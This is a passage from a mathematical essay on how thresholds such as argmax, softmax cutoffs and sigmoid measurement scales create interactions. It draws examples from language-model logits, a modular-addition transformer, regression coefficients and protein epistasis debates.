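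so "output $c$ wins" is the AND of $K-1$ comparisons. If every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so is the difference between any two of them, and each comparison is a linear threshold function.

Three outputs are enough to go beyond a single linear threshold function. Let $s$ be the total of three votes, each 1 or −1, and give the outputs A, B and C the logits $-s$, 2 and $s$. C wins after a unanimous yes, with 3 against 2, and A wins after a unanimous no. B wins whenever the vote splits, because $s$ is then 1 or −1. The rule for when B wins has threshold degree 2, so no weighted sum of the votes with a cutoff can compute it, even though none of the three logits contains an interaction.

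With enough rivals, argmax over linear logits can produce any decision. Suppose $z_c=0$ and each input pattern $a$ that should get a no has its own rival, with the logit $a_1x_1+\dots+a_nx_n-(n-1)$. That logit is 1 at $a$ and at most −1 everywhere else, so the rival beats $c$ only at $a$.

This takes up to $2^n$ rivals, and parity needs half that many. Suppose $c$ should win exactly when the number of noes is even, and suppose some rival beats $c$ on two different inputs where the number is odd. The rival's lead over $c$ is a weighted sum, so flipping a vote where the two inputs differ changes the lead by opposite amounts, and at one of the inputs the lead does not fall. The flip also makes the number of noes even, so the rival beats $c$ on an input where $c$ should win. Each rival can therefore beat $c$ on only one input. Parity of 17 votes takes 65,536 rivals and parity of 18 takes 131,072,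 so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is large enough for the first and too small for the second.

Most tokens also win rarely, which pushes still more of the variance into interactions, as it does for a vote with a high cutoff.

### Two comparisons can need a high-degree score

Suppose two committees of 1,001 people vote separately, and the decision is yes when both have a yes majority. The product of the two vote totals is no use as a score, since it is also positive when both committees vote no. Beigel, Reingold and Spielman found a construction that works, using ratios of polynomials. Let $f$ and $g$ be the two outcomes, valued +1 or −1. Then $f+g-1$ is 1 if both are yes and −1 or −3 otherwise. If the ratios $p_1/q_1$ and $p_2/q_2$ approximate $f$ and $g$ with errors that add up to less than 1, then

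$$\frac{p_1}{q_1}+\frac{p_2}{q_2}-1$$

still has the right sign. When the denominators are positive, multiplying by $q_1q_2$ turns this into an ordinary polynomial with the same sign.

Good ratios exist because of an idea that goes back to Newman in 1964. Let $s$ be one committee's vote total, which is an odd number between −1,001 and 1,001, and define

$$P(s)=(s+1)(s+2)(s+4)\cdots(s+1024),\qquad R(s)=\frac{P(s)-P(-s)}{P(s)+P(-s)} .$$

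For positive $s$, the quotient $P(-s)/P(s)$ is a product of factors $(2^i-s)/(2^i+s)$, each smaller than 1 in absolute value. The factors for the powers of 2 just below and just above $s$ are especially small, so the product is at most 0.03 in absolute value. $R(s)$ is therefore within 0.07 of 1, and by symmetry it is within 0.07 of −1 when $s$ is negative. The numerator has degree 11 and the denominator has degree 10, so the two-committee decision has a score of degree 21. A polynomial needs degree of order 1,001 to approximate a single committee's outcome to within 1/3.

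The construction uses only the sizes of the two scores, so it works for any pair of weighted sums. The required degree depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest distances from the cutoff, and each doubling of that ratio adds one factor to $P$. If no score's size falls below a millionth of its maximum, degree 41 is enough for any number of inputs.

Sherstov (2009), in *The Intersection of Two Halfspaces Has High Threshold Degree*, proved that no other kind of score does much better. If the AND of two decisions on separate inputs has threshold degree $d$, then ratios of degree $4d$ approximate the two decisions with a total error below 1. The threshold degree of the AND can therefore be estimated by studying each decision separately. For two majority votes among $n$ people each, it is of order $\log n$, as O'Donnell and Servedio had conjectured. Four decades earlier, Minsky and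 Papert had shown only that this degree grows without limit.

Weighted votes can need a much higher degree. In the same paper, Sherstov splits $n$ inputs into $\sqrt n$ groups and doubles the weight from each group to the next. The AND of two such votes needs a degree of order $\sqrt n$. Sherstov (2009) raised this to a constant fraction of $n$ in *Optimal bounds for sign-representing the intersection of two halfspaces by polynomials*. Since no decision needs a degree above its number of inputs, only the constant could still improve. The proof picks the weights at random and lets their sizes differ by factors exponential in $n$. For a typical choice, whether the vote total has a particular remainder, modulo an exponentially large number, is almost uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to a constant fraction of $n$. A polynomial in the individual votes then has no advantage over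 one in the total, and the total ranges too widely for a low-degree ratio to work. Sherstov also showed that any score for such a decision has exponentially many terms, even at high degree.

That proof showed that such weights exist and gave a randomized method for finding them. A decade later, Sherstov's *The Hardest Halfspace* (2019) gave an algorithm that computes them in time polynomial in $n$. Any two linear decisions can be turned into comparisons with two rivals by setting $z_c=0$ and giving the rivals the negatives of the two scores, so three linear logits are enough for a choice of nearly maximal threshold degree. But the weights must differ enormously in size, as in odd-max-bit.

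#### Why closeness to the cutoff matters

*UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (Bun and Juvekar, 2026) shows that no polynomial $p(s,t)$, of any degree, is positive whenever $s$ and $t$ are both positive and negative whenever at least one of them is negative, for all such numbers, however small. Close to $(0,0)$, the terms of lowest degree outweigh the others, so they must have the required signs on their own. If their degree is even, reversing the signs of both $s$ and $t$ leaves them unchanged, but they must be positive at (+,+) and negative at (−,−). If their degree is odd, reversing both signs reverses the sign of the result, but it must be negative at both (+,−) and (−,+). On a finite set of inputs, two scores that are never zero stay some distance away from it, so a polynomial that combines them does exist, though the degree it needs can rise as that distance shrinks.

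Threshold degree allows only scores that are weighted sums of products of inputs. Bun and Juvekar's main result is about weighted sums of any $r$ functions of the input, however complicated, provided that every decision in a given class is the sign of some weighted sum of the same $r$ functions. For linear decisions in $d$ dimensions, $r=d+1$ is enough. For ANDs of two linear decisions, $r$ must be exponential in $d$, even when all the weights and inputs are whole numbers of moderate length. For these ANDs on $n$ two-valued inputs, $r$ must be at least exponential in $\sqrt n$. Earlier examples had shown only a much smaller increase. The first proofs, of a somewhat weaker bound, came from GPT-6 Astra, and Bun and Juvekar simplified and strengthened them.

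#### Learning from wins and losses

An observer who sees which output won can use a linear program to find logits that fit the outcomes, because each example gives $K-1$ linear inequalities on the unknown weights. The problem is harder for an observer who sees only whether $c$ won. When $c$ loses, at least one comparison failed, but the observer doesn't know which, and "at least one of these inequalities is false" is not a linear condition.

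Until this year, nobody had a method that learned even the AND of two arbitrary linear decisions, from arbitrary examples, in less than exponential time. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, found one that takes time $2^{\sqrt n\,(\log n)^{O(k)}}$ for any decision that depends on $k$ linear decisions. Its running time is doubly exponential in $k$, which rules it out for a large vocabulary. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) reduces this to

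$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\sqrt{n\,\log(1/\rho)\,\log k}\right)\right),$$

times a polynomial factor, for an AND of $k$ linear decisions when every example stays at least $\rho$ away from each boundary. Going from 2 rivals to 100,000 then multiplies the exponent by about 4. The dependence on $n$ is still far too steep for the thousands of internal variables in a language model.

### Outputs that can never win

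A language model's logits are linear in its last internal state, a list of $h$ numbers called the embedding. The logit of token $j$ is the dot product of the embedding with a weight vector $w_j$, plus a constant in some models. Since $h$ is much smaller than the number of tokens, the logits can't vary independently, and some tokens may never have the highest logit.

In the simplest case, the embedding is a single number $e$ and the three outputs have weights −1, 0 and 1. Their logits are $-e$, 0 and $e$, and the middle one is never the largest. The same happens whenever $w_c$ is a weighted average of the other weight vectors, because the logit of $c$ is then the same average of the other logits, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Adding a constant to its logit can let the middle output win. In the three-voter example, B has the weight 0 and wins because its constant is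 2.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 150 public models. They used a linear program to test whether any embedding satisfies all $K-1$ comparisons for a token $c$ at once. Since this is slow for a whole vocabulary, they first ran a quick search for an embedding where $c$ wins, and used the linear program only for the tokens on which the search failed. They found tokens that can't win in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of the 7 language models, which included BERT and GPT-2. Nearly all of these tokens were noise, such as odd single characters and fragments of misspelled words.

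The models in that search are old, but later theory gives little reason to expect the problem in larger ones. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes that low rank doesn't in principle limit which token can rank first. Two dimensions are enough if training can place the weight vectors freely. If the vectors are at different points on a circle, each token scores highest when the embedding points in the direction of its vector.

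Ties for first place require more dimensions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a model can give any chosen set of $k$ tokens equal logits, higher than all the rest, if and only if the embedding dimension $h$ is at least $2k$. Fewer dimensions fail because of Radon's theorem, which states that any $h+2$ points in $h$ dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other. With $h=2k-1$ there are $2k+1$ points, so the smaller group has at most $k$ of them. Its tokens can't all beat the other group's tokens, because a weighted average of their logits equals a weighted average of the others'. For $k=1$ this gives the two dimensions of the circle, and an embedding of 1,024 numbers is enough for any set of 512 tokens.

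Basri and Jacobs (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely*, proving that even an output matrix with random weights allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. These idealized settings assume that the rest of the network can produce whatever embedding is best. A real network might never produce the embedding that a rare token needs, and we can't tell from the output weights alone whether it does.

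When a token can never have the largest logit, we can prove it from the last layer's weights alone, without listing any interactions. This is attractive for safety because it guarantees that if the model always picks the largest logit, it will never choose the token, on any input. The guarantee doesn't hold when the model samples, because softmax gives every token a positive probability.

### Adding modulo 113 with five frequencies

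Nobody has taken apart the full calculation from input to argmax for a large language model, but it is possible for very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has one logit for each possible answer $c$ from 0 to 112. Its logits are close to

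$$z_c(a,b)\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\alpha_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

The network uses sines and cosines to represent each input as points on circles. It then uses the trigonometric addition formulas to turn products of these into sines and cosines of the sum. All five cosines in the formula are largest when $c$ is the right answer, and they partly cancel at wrong answers.

This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues used it in place of the network's own logits, the test loss fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the remaining 5% made the network's predictions slightly worse. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, and removing the others slightly improved its performance.

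The decision is the exact sum. As a function of the same cosines, the indicator that $c$ is the right answer is

$$\mathbf 1[a+b\equiv c]=\frac1{113}+\frac2{113}\sum_{k=1}^{56}\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}.$$

After argmax, all 56 non-zero frequencies appear with equal coefficients. The five that the network uses hold 5/56 of the non-constant weight, or about 9%, and argmax supplies the rest. A complete description of the network's behavior in terms of frequencies would therefore include 51 frequencies that the network does not compute in its logits.

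Frequencies here play the part that products of bits play in a Fourier expansion, but the analogy with degree is loose. The step from score to decision increases the number of terms, but a higher frequency isn't a higher-order term. Frequency 52 isn't of higher order than frequency 14, because multiplying all the numbers by a suitable constant modulo 113 turns any nonzero frequency into any other. The logits also already contain interactions, since $\cos(a+b)$ expands into products of functions of $a$ and $b$.

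A single frequency would already give the right answer every time, because 113 is prime and each cosine has only one peak among the 113 answers. The difference lies in the margin. With equal coefficients $\alpha_k=1$, the scores are:

| Frequencies in the score | Right answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 1 | 0.998 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 5 | 2.59 |
| all 56 | 56 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, a 0.2% error in the score can change the answer. With five, the correct answer scores comfortably higher than the rest, and the wrong answers with the closest scores are off by 16 in either direction.

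McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that this is typical. For modulus $n$, on the order of $\log n$ randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a good margin. By their bound, with nine random frequencies at modulus 113, the correct answer outscores every wrong one by at least 0.4 per frequency, with probability at least 1/2. They trained networks of several kinds over a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies grows like the logarithm of the modulus. Networks rarely learn a single frequency. Those with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all the frequencies, which gives the largest possible margin. So two networks that always give the same answers can use very different numbers of frequencies.

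The length of the list also depends on the basis used to write it. Researchers found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used all the ordinary frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this density comes from the choice of basis. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 × 6 becomes 2 + 3 = 5 in exponents, and the fifth power of 3 is 5, which is 12 modulo 7. The network's internal representation is sparse again when written in frequencies of the exponent. The exact product still needs all of these new frequencies, for the same reason that the exact sum needs all of its frequencies.

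### Parity from two layers of thresholds

In all of these examples, thresholding comes last. A deep network also thresholds at intermediate layers and uses the results as inputs to later scores, which can raise the threshold degree from 1 to the maximum in two steps.

Let $m$ be the number of noes among $n$ votes. The first layer has $n$ units. Unit $j$ outputs 1 if $m\ge j$ and 0 otherwise, so each one thresholds a plain count. The second layer adds up these outputs with alternating signs:

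$$\mathbf 1[m\ge1]-\mathbf 1[m\ge2]+\mathbf 1[m\ge3]-\dots$$

If $m=3$, the first three units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If $m=4$, it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. The sum is 1 whenever $m$ is odd and 0 whenever $m$ is even, so comparing it with 1/2 gives the parity of the votes. Parity of $n$ inputs has threshold degree $n$, yet every score in this network is a weighted sum. The network doesn't need exponential weights or fine precision, because every weight is 1 or −1 and the final score is always 1/2 away from its cutoff. For 1,001 votes, it uses 1,001 units, while argmax over linear logits would need $2^{1000}$ rival outputs.

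The units in most real networks don't output 0 or 1. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its score when that is positive and 0 otherwise. These units compute parity just as easily:

$$m-2\max(0,m-1)+2\max(0,m-2)-2\max(0,m-3)+\dots$$

This sum zigzags between 0 and 1 as $m$ increases. At $m=3$, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

The second layer adds expressive power only because the first layer thresholds its counts. If the first layer passed on the raw counts, the second layer would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just another weighted sum of the votes.

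Sherstov's first 2009 paper also gives a general rule for stacking decisions. If a decision $F$ takes as its inputs several copies of a decision $f$, each on its own variables, the threshold degree of the whole is at least the threshold degree of $F$ times that of $f$. Take the rule "yes unless the three inputs agree", which argmax over three linear logits computes, and stack it so that each triple of answers becomes the input to another copy. The rule equals a polynomial of degree 2,

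$$\tfrac12\left(1-x_1x_2-x_1x_3-x_2x_3\right),$$

so $L$ layers have degree at most $2^L$, and by Sherstov's theorem their threshold degree is at least $2^L$. Ten layers take 59,049 inputs and have threshold degree exactly 1,024. The whole stack consists of 29,524 small choices, each with three logits that a person could read at a glance.

When both parts have threshold degree 1, the theorem guarantees only that their combination has threshold degree at least 1. The two-committee vote is such a case, and the argument about ratios shows that its degree is actually of order $\log n$.

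#### Features that switch on

The features that researchers extract from language models also involve a cutoff. A standard sparse autoencoder computes each feature by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, adding a constant, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. The feature is therefore active only when a linear function of the internal state at that point exceeds a threshold. If that state is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the later feature's activation can depend on interactions between them, even though their contributions only add.

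Suppose three earlier features each contribute 1 to a later feature with a cutoff of 1.5. The later feature is 0 when at most one of the three is present, 0.5 when two are, and 1.5 when all three are. Its value is therefore 0.5 times the number of pairs present, so a researcher who removes the earlier features singly and in pairs would find that every two of them interact. The cutoff creates these interactions, since the score before it is just the sum of the three contributions. The next layer receives the value after the cutoff, so the interactions affect everything downstream.

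A score in a deep network is therefore low-degree only relative to a particular set of variables. The parity network's final score is linear in the thresholded counts but has degree $n$ in the votes. Any list of a model's score interactions has to specify which layer's variables it uses. If the list is written in terms of the input, and the score depends on the input through several layers of cutoffs, it can be as long as the list of interactions for the decision itself.

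### Generated text

When a model generates text, each token it chooses becomes part of the input for the next choice. This puts a threshold between each step and the next, even in a model whose logits are linear in the tokens so far.

Consider a staircase light with two switches, which is on when exactly one switch is up. A prompt describes the positions of the switches, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with +1 for up and −1 for down. If the model has to answer "on" or "off" immediately, a linear score can't do it, because this is the exclusive-or. Now let the model write one token first. It writes "both" ($t=1$) if $x_1+x_2-1$ is positive and "not both" ($t=-1$) otherwise. Then it answers "on" if

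$$x_1+x_2-2t-1$$

is positive, and "off" otherwise.

| $x_1$, $x_2$ | First score | First token | Second score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up, up | 1 | both | −1 | off |
| up, down | −1 | not both | 1 | on |
| down, up | −1 | not both | 1 | on |
| down, down | −3 | not both | −1 | off |

Both scores are weighted sums, but the answer has threshold degree 2 in the switches. The extra token acts as a hidden unit in the parity network. The same method works for a light with 1,001 switches if the model goes through them one at a time and tracks the light's state after each one. Each switch after the first takes two tokens, so after 2,000 tokens the model has computed the parity of 1,001 inputs, using a weighted sum at every step.

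The number of possible texts grows just as fast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) divides the space of internal states into regions by which token is most likely to come next, then by the most likely next two tokens, next three and so on. The regions become exponentially smaller as the sequence gets longer. The next token depends only on the final state at the last position, but a longer continuation depends on the states for the whole prompt. A difference in internal state too small to change the next token can still change the tenth.

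Because the tokens don't record the margin, a decision made by a narrow margin can lead to a later one with a wide margin. Suppose both switches are up, so that the first score is 1, and a small disturbance pushes it below zero. The model writes "not both", and the second score becomes 1 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 3. The model then wrongly answers "on", with three times the margin of any correct answer in the table. The logits at the second step don't show that the first choice was close.

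## Soft thresholds and the choice of measurement scale

A language model doesn't have to pick the token with the largest logit. It can also draw the next token at random, with probabilities that a function called *softmax* computes from the logits:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

The number $T$ is the *temperature*. As it falls toward zero, the token with the largest logit gets almost all of the probability, and softmax turns into argmax. As it rises, the probabilities become more equal. With only two outputs, the probability of the first depends only on $u=(z_1-z_2)/T$, through the *sigmoid*

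$$\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

Near $u=0$, the sigmoid is almost the straight line $1/2+u/4$, so the probability there is close to a linear function of the score. Far from zero, the sigmoid flattens out at 0 or 1. If nearly all inputs fall on these flat ends, it behaves like a hard threshold.

Suppose the outcome of the three-person vote is yes with probability $\sigma(s/T)$, where $s$ is the sum of the votes. Like the hard decision, this probability expands into a constant, one term for each vote, and a term in the product of all three.

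| Temperature | P(yes), two against one | P(yes), unanimous | Share of variance from the three-way term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 15.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 23.6% |
| toward 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every weight in the score. A network whose logits differ by large amounts therefore behaves almost like a hard threshold even at temperature 1.

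### The same two features on four scales

Suppose the logit for a yes is −4, and each of two features raises it by 2 when present. Their interaction is the value with both features, minus the values with each one alone, plus the value with neither. In the 0/1 coding, this is the coefficient on the product of the two features.

| Features present | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Decision (logit above −1) |
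|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 | 0 |
| first only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0 |
| second only | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 | 1 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **0.28** | **−0.46** | **1** |

The interaction is zero in the logit, positive in the probability and negative in the log probability, and all three results are correct. The second feature adds 0.10 to the probability when the first is absent and 0.38 when it is present, so the features reinforce each other on the probability scale. It multiplies the probability by 6.6 when the first is absent and by 4.2 when it is present, so each feature reduces the other's proportional effect.

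The interaction in the decision also depends on the cutoff, even when the features and their effects on the logit stay the same. If the cutoff is −3 instead of −1, either feature alone is enough for a yes, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

### Log-probabilities contain interactions, logit differences don't

Researchers often work with log-probabilities because they undo the exponential in softmax. They don't undo the sum in the denominator, though. At temperature 1,

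$$\log p_c=z_c-\log\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and the last term is not linear even when every logit is. It can create an interaction in a token whose own logit neither feature touches. Take three tokens A, B and C, all with logit 0, and suppose one feature adds 2 to B's logit and another adds 2 to C's. The log-probability of A is −1.10 with neither feature, −2.24 with either one and −2.76 with both. The interaction is 0.62, although A's logit is 0 throughout. The first feature takes probability away from A, and so does the second, but there is less left to take the second time.

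The normalizing term is the same for every token, so B and C have the same interaction of 0.62. The term drops out when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

$$\log p_a-\log p_b=z_a-z_b .$$

If the logits are linear, so is this difference, whatever happens to the rest of the vocabulary.

The log-odds of a token against all the others, $\log\big(p_c/(1-p_c)\big)$, is what statisticians usually mean by a logit. With two outputs, it equals the difference between their logits. With more than two, it contains a sum over the other tokens, and the interaction returns, with a value of 0.87 for A in the example.

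### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Psychologists ran into this problem with memory experiments. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses a hypothetical experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Accuracy falls more in the second condition, and a researcher would like to conclude from this interaction that forgetting is faster there. But the researcher cares about the quality of the stored information, and accuracy is some unknown increasing function of that quality. Loftus draws four such functions. Two preserve the interaction, one makes it disappear and one reverses it.

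Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% in the first condition and from 80% to 50% in the second. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points. In log-odds, the first fall is 1.56 and the second is 1.39, so forgetting is slightly faster in the first condition on that scale.

An interaction is *removable* if some increasing change of scale eliminates it. According to Loftus, if the function from the underlying quantity to measured accuracy is known only to be increasing, a researcher can trust only crossover interactions, where the order of two conditions depends on the level of the other variable. Knowing that the function is S-shaped does not make other interactions trustworthy, because such a function bends upward in one part and downward in another. If the function bends only downward, a researcher can also trust an interaction in which the curves spread apart toward higher accuracy.

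For a yes/no decision, the corresponding question is whether some linear score produces it, meaning whether its threshold degree is 1. No linear score produces the exclusive-or, which is a crossover because flipping one switch turns the light on or off depending on the other switch. With more than two inputs, a decision without crossovers can still need a nonlinear score. Minsky and Papert's rule requires at least one yes in every box, so an extra yes can never turn the answer into a no, and there are no crossovers. But with ten large enough boxes, the rule needs a score of degree 10.

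Loftus adds that the problem goes away when the function is known exactly, because one can then convert the data to the scale of interest. Softmax is known exactly, so at the last step of a language model we can tell whether an interaction comes from the logits or from the conversion to probabilities. We only have to choose which quantity matters for the purpose at hand.

#### Regression coefficients with the wrong sign

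Researchers can misread interactions even when they know the function that turns scores into probabilities. A logit regression predicts a yes/no outcome by passing a weighted sum through a sigmoid, and researchers often include a product of two variables in the sum to test for an interaction. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, point out that the coefficient on this product is not the interaction in the probability and can have the opposite sign. The significance test that standard software prints with the coefficient doesn't apply to the interaction in the probability either.

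For example, suppose the score is 0 with neither variable, 2 with either one alone and 4.5 with both. The coefficient on the product is then +0.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.989, and their interaction is −0.27, because one variable alone already raises the probability to 0.881 and leaves the second little room to raise it further. According to the blog Data Colada, reversals of this kind are quite likely in practice.

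### Hidden additive traits in proteins

Geneticists call an interaction between mutations *epistasis*. To study it, they choose a few mutations in a protein or a genome, build a variant with each combination, and measure a trait such as growth rate or how tightly the protein binds its target. Five mutations give 32 variants, and the expansion of the trait has 32 coefficients.

Nobody knows in advance how the mutations' effects combine into the measurement. The effects may add up in a hidden trait, with the measured trait a curved function of the hidden one. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated this case with a saturating curve, in which a hidden trait $P$ gives a measured trait of $3P/(1+2P)$. Suppose three mutations each add 1/3 to $P$. The measured trait is then 0 with none of them, 0.6 with one, 0.857 with two and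 1 with all three. Each pair has an interaction of −0.343, and the three together have an interaction of 1 − 3 × 0.857 + 3 × 0.6 = 0.229. Sailer and Harms gave five mutations random additive effects and found interactions up to the fourth order when their analysis ignored the curve.

Their remedy starts from a plot of the measured trait against the sum of each variant's average single effects. A curved scale bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions scatter individual points around the bend. So they fitted a smooth increasing curve, reversed it to put the data on a straight scale, and only then computed the interactions. On simulated data with known interactions, the recovered coefficients matched the true ones with an $R^2$ of 0.93, against 0.24 without the correction. ($R^2$ is the share of the variance that a fit explains.)

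Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven published datasets in which other researchers had reported high-order interactions. Five had a curved scale. In one of these, a set of mutations in an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, two large pairwise interactions shrank to nearly zero after the correction, and 6 of the 27 interaction coefficients changed sign. All seven datasets still had statistically significant interactions of fourth order or higher. Interactions of third order or higher accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation, averaging 12.7%.

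Sailer and Harms note that scientists had measured and published the datasets behind that average because the data looked interesting, so the datasets may not be typical. The average also depends on the choice of curve, because a more flexible curve accounts for more of the variation and leaves less for the interactions.

#### Twenty datasets and one sigmoid

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, came to a very different view of how much high-order interactions matter. They reanalyzed 20 datasets on antibodies, enzymes, fluorescent proteins and other proteins, with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants each. Their model adds up the effects of a variant's amino acids, and of pairs of them if desired, into a score $s$, and then predicts the measurement as

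$$y=L+\frac{U-L}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest values that the trait can show. They estimated the effects and the two limits together and tested the predictions on held-out data.

| Terms in the score | Median $R^2$ without the sigmoid | Median $R^2$ with the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0.59 | 0.91–0.92 |
| Single effects and pairs | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Park and colleagues give the single-effect figure as 0.91 in one analysis and 0.92 in another. With pairs included, no dataset fell below 0.92, and adding third-order terms raised the median by only about 0.02. They also looked for variants where the pairwise model's prediction was off by more than 20% of the trait's range. Six datasets had none, and in the others they made up at most 2% of variants.

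The sigmoid helps most where many variants sit at a limit of the measurement. The extreme case is a set of 65,536 variants of an influenza antibody, only 81 of which detectably bind one of its targets. Separate effects explain 1% of the variance without the sigmoid and 97% with it. The 1% is unsurprising because, by the level-1 inequality, separate effects can explain at most about 1.7% of the variance in any yes/no outcome this rare.

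For the same antibody and a different strain of the virus, the average variant has a score of −7.8, which corresponds to being bound 0.04% of the time. Three key mutations each add between 2.1 and 2.6 to the score, and binding is measurable only when all three are present. The mutations therefore show a three-way interaction when the outcome is whether binding is detectable, but almost no interaction in the score.

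#### The reply

Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), whose earlier experiments produced several of the datasets, disputed this reading in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, partly over how mutations are coded. Park and colleagues measure effects relative to the average over all variants, and attribute much of the earlier evidence for high-order interactions to analyses that measure effects relative to one reference protein. Dupic and colleagues show that when each site has two options, this is the difference between coding mutations as +1/−1 and as 0/1. As in the three-person vote, the choice of code changes the coefficients but not the function they describe, and with ordinary least squares the two codes make identical predictions at every order. The method that performed badly in Park and colleagues' comparison estimates each coefficient from a few individual variants, and most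 of the original studies hadn't used it.

A sigmoid converts the energy that holds two molecules together into the fraction of molecules that are bound. In many of the 20 datasets the trait is already an energy, calculated from measurements at several concentrations, so Dupic and colleagues see no physical reason to convert it again. They also show that pairwise interactions can look like saturation. They simulated 12 mutations with additive effects and just four pairwise interactions, then fitted only the single effects. The measured trait bent away from the additive prediction as if it were saturating. Fitting a curve to that bend would hide the four real interactions and distort the single effects.

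The same pattern appears even when a trait's value is random for every variant, a case considered in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023). Each mutation then appears to help weak variants more than strong ones because of regression to the mean. Adding a mutation replaces one random value with another, so the change is on average the mean minus the old value. Plotted against the old value, the change has a slope of −1, and the old value accounts for about half of its variance. Diminishing returns therefore don't show that the underlying trait is additive.

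Dupic and colleagues also object to explained variance as a measure of importance. In one of their simulations, the third-order terms were as large in total as the single effects, but adding them barely increased the variance explained. In one of the antibody datasets, cross-validation selected a model with interactions up to the fifth order. Some fifth-order coefficients reached 0.5, while the estimated measurement error was about 0.005. Such terms can determine which sequences of single mutations evolution can follow, even if they matter little on average. On this point the two groups are largely answering different questions, one about the average case and the other about the worst case. Dupic and colleagues accept that in some datasets single effects and pairs explain almost all of the variance.

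#### What lies below the detection limit

Park and colleagues and Dupic and colleagues disagree about proteins that fail to bind. Suppose three mutations do nothing individually or in pairs, but together produce detectable binding. Park and colleagues' model gives each mutation a large additive effect and places the variants with fewer mutations at different points below the detection limit. Dupic and colleagues object that this can imply binding too weak to be physically plausible. They argue that the three mutations really act jointly, for instance because several contacts have to form before the protein can bind.

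Measurements that stop at the limit can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same readings. Finding out whether the variants below the limit really differ requires a more sensitive instrument or an independent reason to trust the curve. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the curve directly where possible, and otherwise using a censored regression, which treats a reading at the limit as "this value or lower" and leaves the readings inside the range alone. In an earlier analysis of their own data, they tried a sigmoid-like transformation and found that it changed the best order of interaction by at most one.

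Their argument about energies is less secure, because energies aren't always additive. One dataset that Sailer and Harms examined recorded binding energies between a protein and DNA, and its scale curved upward. They knew of no physical reason for this, and suggested that the mutations might be changing two properties at once. *Energy landscapes of peptide-MHC binding* studies how protein fragments bind to the molecules that display them to the immune system. For one class of these molecules, it models the binding energy as $L+\lambda L^2$, where the hidden trait $L$ is a sum of separate contributions. For another class it uses specific pairwise terms. *A Thermodynamic Cycle to Predict the Competitive Inhibition Outcomes* expects energies to be non-additive when the mutated positions are close together, and treats the extent of higher-order effects as an open question. An energy could therefore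 be a curved function of an additive trait, although this doesn't show that a sigmoid is the right curve for the antibody data.

Both kinds of interaction may well be present at once, as *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* found in β-lactamase, a type of antibiotic-destroying enzyme that one of Sailer and Harms's datasets also covers. One way to separate them is to check for a pattern that the curve imposes. If all the mutations raise the hidden trait and the curve bends only downward, any group of mutations adds less to the measured value of a variant that already carries more of the others. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) calls this kind of pattern, in which the difference between the group's effects always has the same sign, universal epistasis. Specific interactions need not follow it. A sigmoid bends upward below its midpoint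 and downward above it, so the test works only on data from one side.

#### Complicated paths from an additive trait

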